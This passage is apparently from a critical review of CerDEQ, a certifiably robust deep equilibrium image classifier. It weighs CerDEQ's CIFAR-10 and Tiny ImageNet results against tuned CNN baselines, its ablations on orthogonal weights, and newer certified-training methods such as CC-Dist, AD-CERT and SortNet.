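The comparison with IBP-MonDEQ is less controlled, because the two models differ in both design and training recipe. Li and colleagues attribute their model's advantage partly to orthogonal weights, but the ablation they cite tests other ways of limiting the weights, not the one IBP-MonDEQ uses.

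### Is the gain larger than the noise?

The 0.6-point gain over the CNN corresponds to about 60 of the 10,000 test images. If the ± values are standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 points, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain it. If they are standard errors of the averages, the interval includes zero. The 1.4-point gain in standard error (the error rate on unperturbed images) is less likely to be due to chance.

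The strength of the baseline is a bigger concern than chance. The certified error of a seven-layer CNN depends heavily on how it is trained:

| Training of the seven-layer CNN | Standard error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| CerDEQ's settings | 52.73% | 66.75% |
| Fast-IBP, average of five runs by Li and colleagues | 51.72% | 65.58% |
| Fast-IBP, original published result | 51.06% | 65.03% |
| Plain IBP, later benchmark | 51.49% | 64.72% |

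Melis and colleagues quote the last row from CTBench, a library that runs many certified training methods in a common set-up. The row's certified error is the same as that of CerDEQ's best run. The four results may differ in the details of the network or the verifier, but they span two points, over three times CerDEQ's gain. A well-tuned CNN could therefore have matched CerDEQ's certified error, although CerDEQ's average standard error is about a point lower.

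An attack with 20 gradient steps per image on the best CerDEQ run produced an error of 62.1%, which is 2.6 points below the certified error. Even a perfect verifier could therefore lower this network's certified error by at most 2.6 points, and possibly less, because Yang and colleagues found that standard attacks can miss weaknesses in equilibrium models. Most of the certified error comes from images that the network does misclassify, rather than from loose bounds, so reducing it would take a better network.

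### Tiny ImageNet and training time

For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues added a fourth equilibrium layer and trained for 80 epochs. They compared CerDEQ with the CNN and with an ℓ∞-distance network, which uses a different kind of neuron.

| Model | Standard error, ε = 1/255 | Certified error, ε = 1/255 | Standard error, ε = 8/255 | Certified error, ε = 8/255 |
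|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CNN | 74.29% | 82.36% | 89.69% | 95.44% |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 78.18% | 83.69% | 88.99% | 94.22% |
| CerDEQ | 73.51% | 82.16% | 87.98% | 94.45% |

At the smaller ε, CerDEQ's certified error is 0.2 points below the CNN's, a difference too small to tell which model is better without a spread between runs. At the larger ε, Li and colleagues describe an improvement of nearly 20%. This is a relative improvement, as the certified share of images rises by about one percentage point, from 4.56% to 5.55%. The numbers for the other two models at this ε are best results from earlier work, not averages.

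CerDEQ's slowest epoch on Tiny ImageNet took 877 seconds on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so 80 epochs take at most about 19.5 hours. With Fast-IBP, WideResNet took 450 seconds per epoch and ResNeXt took 650. With CROWN-IBP, which trains with tighter bounds, they took 600 and 900. Li and colleagues don't report a time for the seven-layer CNN, the closest competitor in accuracy. They attribute CerDEQ's extra time to the equilibrium solver and to making the weights orthogonal after every update.

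### Do settled bounds explain the result?

Li and colleagues attribute CerDEQ's advantage to how its boxes grow. In a trained CNN, the boxes widened by orders of magnitude from the first layer to the last, while in CerDEQ they levelled off after a few iterations. In their view, deep feedforward networks have to trade off expressive power against box width, whereas an equilibrium layer gets infinite depth without that trade-off.

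This comparison matches a CNN's layers with an equilibrium model's iterations, although each layer computes new features from the last and each iteration refines the same features. Boxes that settle are not necessarily narrow, since a feedforward network's boxes also settle when the network is written as one equilibrium layer. CerDEQ's three stacked layers are the better counterpart to the CNN's seven, and boxes can still widen from one layer to the next. In a test of two initialisation methods, CerDEQ's output boxes were dozens of times as large as its input boxes during the first five epochs with both methods.

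We also learn little from the width of a box unless we compare it with the leads. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight in seven layers multiplies both the width of the final box and the leads by 128, so the certificates stay the same.

There is better evidence that depth makes certified training harder. Li and colleagues trained CNNs with five to ten layers and found that performance declined as depth increased. But this finding fits equally well with another explanation, that CerDEQ does well because it behaves like a shallow, wide network. CerDEQ has three layers, and their feedback is weak because W is scaled so that the first pass produces most of the output. Li and colleagues estimate that, at the start of training, feedback at most doubles the average width of a layer's box. Training the same three layers with W set to zero, or with only two or three iterations, would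 help to separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

### What orthogonal weights contribute

The ablations suggest that the treatment of the weights matters. Li and colleagues replaced orthogonalization with two simpler ways of keeping the equations solvable and trained each model for 70 epochs at ε = 8/255.

| Equilibrium model | Standard error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
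| Weight normalization | 56.34 ± 0.32% | 69.84 ± 0.13% |
| Spectral normalization | 57.43 ± 0.41% | 68.66 ± 0.15% |
| Orthogonalization (CerDEQ) | 53.43 ± 0.33% | 67.21 ± 0.12% |

Orthogonalization lowers the certified error by 1.5 to 2.6 points, well beyond the spread between runs. Without it, the equilibrium models have no clear advantage over the CNN, whose certified error after the same number of epochs was 68.81%. One of them roughly matches the CNN, and the other is a point worse.

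With orthogonal weights, the CNN's certified error after 200 epochs was 71.66%, up from 66.75% without them, and its standard error was 69.59%, up from 52.73%. Li and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium structure is superior, because it performs better even under a strict constraint.

That conclusion goes too far, because the constraint affects the two networks differently. An equilibrium layer has two weight matrices, and CerDEQ constrains W, which carries the feedback, but not U, which carries the input. In a CNN, orthogonalization constrains the weights that pass information from layer to layer. The experiment shows that this constraint harms a CNN, but it doesn't show how a CNN would perform with one constrained and one unconstrained matrix per layer.

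Other changes had smaller effects. Penalising the layer's sensitivity to its own state, a common way to stabilise equilibrium models, left the certified error almost unchanged at 67.31%. Certified accuracy rose and then fell as Li and colleagues increased the weight on either the ordinary loss or the two penalties, so both weights need tuning.

Together, the ablations suggest that orthogonal feedback weights counteract the harm that the constraint does to the equilibrium model. They do not show that solving for an equilibrium lowers the certified error of a network that does not need the constraint.

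### Newer feedforward networks

The best recent ReLU networks have only slightly lower certified errors at ε = 8/255, but they classify many more unperturbed images correctly. Their training losses combine boxes with attacks. In CC-IBP, for example, each lead in the loss is a weighted average of the lead under attack and the box's lower limit on that lead. If the lead under attack is 1, the lower limit is −3 and the box has a weight of 0.1, the loss uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6.

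The result is not a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss, so a verifier must provide the guarantee after training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows up to 600 seconds per image for a verifier that splits neurons into cases. Its method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher trained against attacks and pulls the new network's hidden features towards the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead.

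The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs, and the CerDEQ figures are averages over five.

| Model | Standard error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| CerDEQ | 50.34% | 64.98% |
| CNN with CC-IBP | 45.87% | 65.11% |
| CNN with CC-Dist | 44.82% | 64.95% |
| CNN with AD-CERT | 46.31% | 64.16% |
| SortNet | 45.16% | 59.61% |

CerDEQ's certified error is still level with that of two of the three CNNs, but its standard error is 4.0 to 5.5 points higher than theirs. The 0.03-point difference in certified error between CerDEQ and CC-Dist is not meaningful, because the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist is ±0.5 points.

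Certified accuracy has improved much more on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255. AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of images, compared with 17.84% for CerDEQ and 19.82% for plain IBP in CTBench. Mixed losses help more here because the box loss lowers standard accuracy too much when perturbations are small.

An equilibrium model could use a mixed loss too, since both the attack and the box are available during training. But a network trained this way needs a verifier tighter than boxes, such as Craft, which takes far longer per image.

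SortNet, the clear leader in the table, uses no ReLU neurons and belongs to a family of networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the largest change in their inputs. In another member of the family, the ℓ∞-distance network, each neuron returns the largest absolute difference between an input and its corresponding weight, as appliedAI's *boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* explains. With inputs (0.3, 0.4) and weights (0, 1), the neuron returns 0.6. If every input moves by at most 0.1, the output also moves by at most 0.1. This holds through any number of layers, so input changes of at most ε cannot change a prediction if the gap between the two largest logits is more than 2ε.

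ℓ∞-distance networks keep boxes from growing with depth without solving for an equilibrium. They are hard to train because the largest difference usually depends on a single input, so the gradient reaches only one weight per neuron. Li and colleagues note that these networks need thousands of epochs. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at ε = 8/255, which would also apply to CerDEQ.

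### Later training of equilibrium models

No later equilibrium model appears to have improved on CerDEQ's certified error at this ε. Davydov et al. trained their equilibrium models on handwritten digits, while Havens et al. and Gao et al. certified robustness to input changes of limited Euclidean length. Xie and Alanwar use settled boxes in training, but for recurrent models.

Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, instead certifies the numerical accuracy of the solution. His method starts from an input whose equilibrium is known, gradually changes it into the desired input, and tracks the equilibrium as the input changes. Training aims to fit the given examples to within a chosen precision, and the program returns either a certified success or an inconclusive result. The proof checker Lean has verified the core of the theory. A network trained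 this way can fit its examples to many decimal places and still change its prediction when a pixel's value changes slightly.
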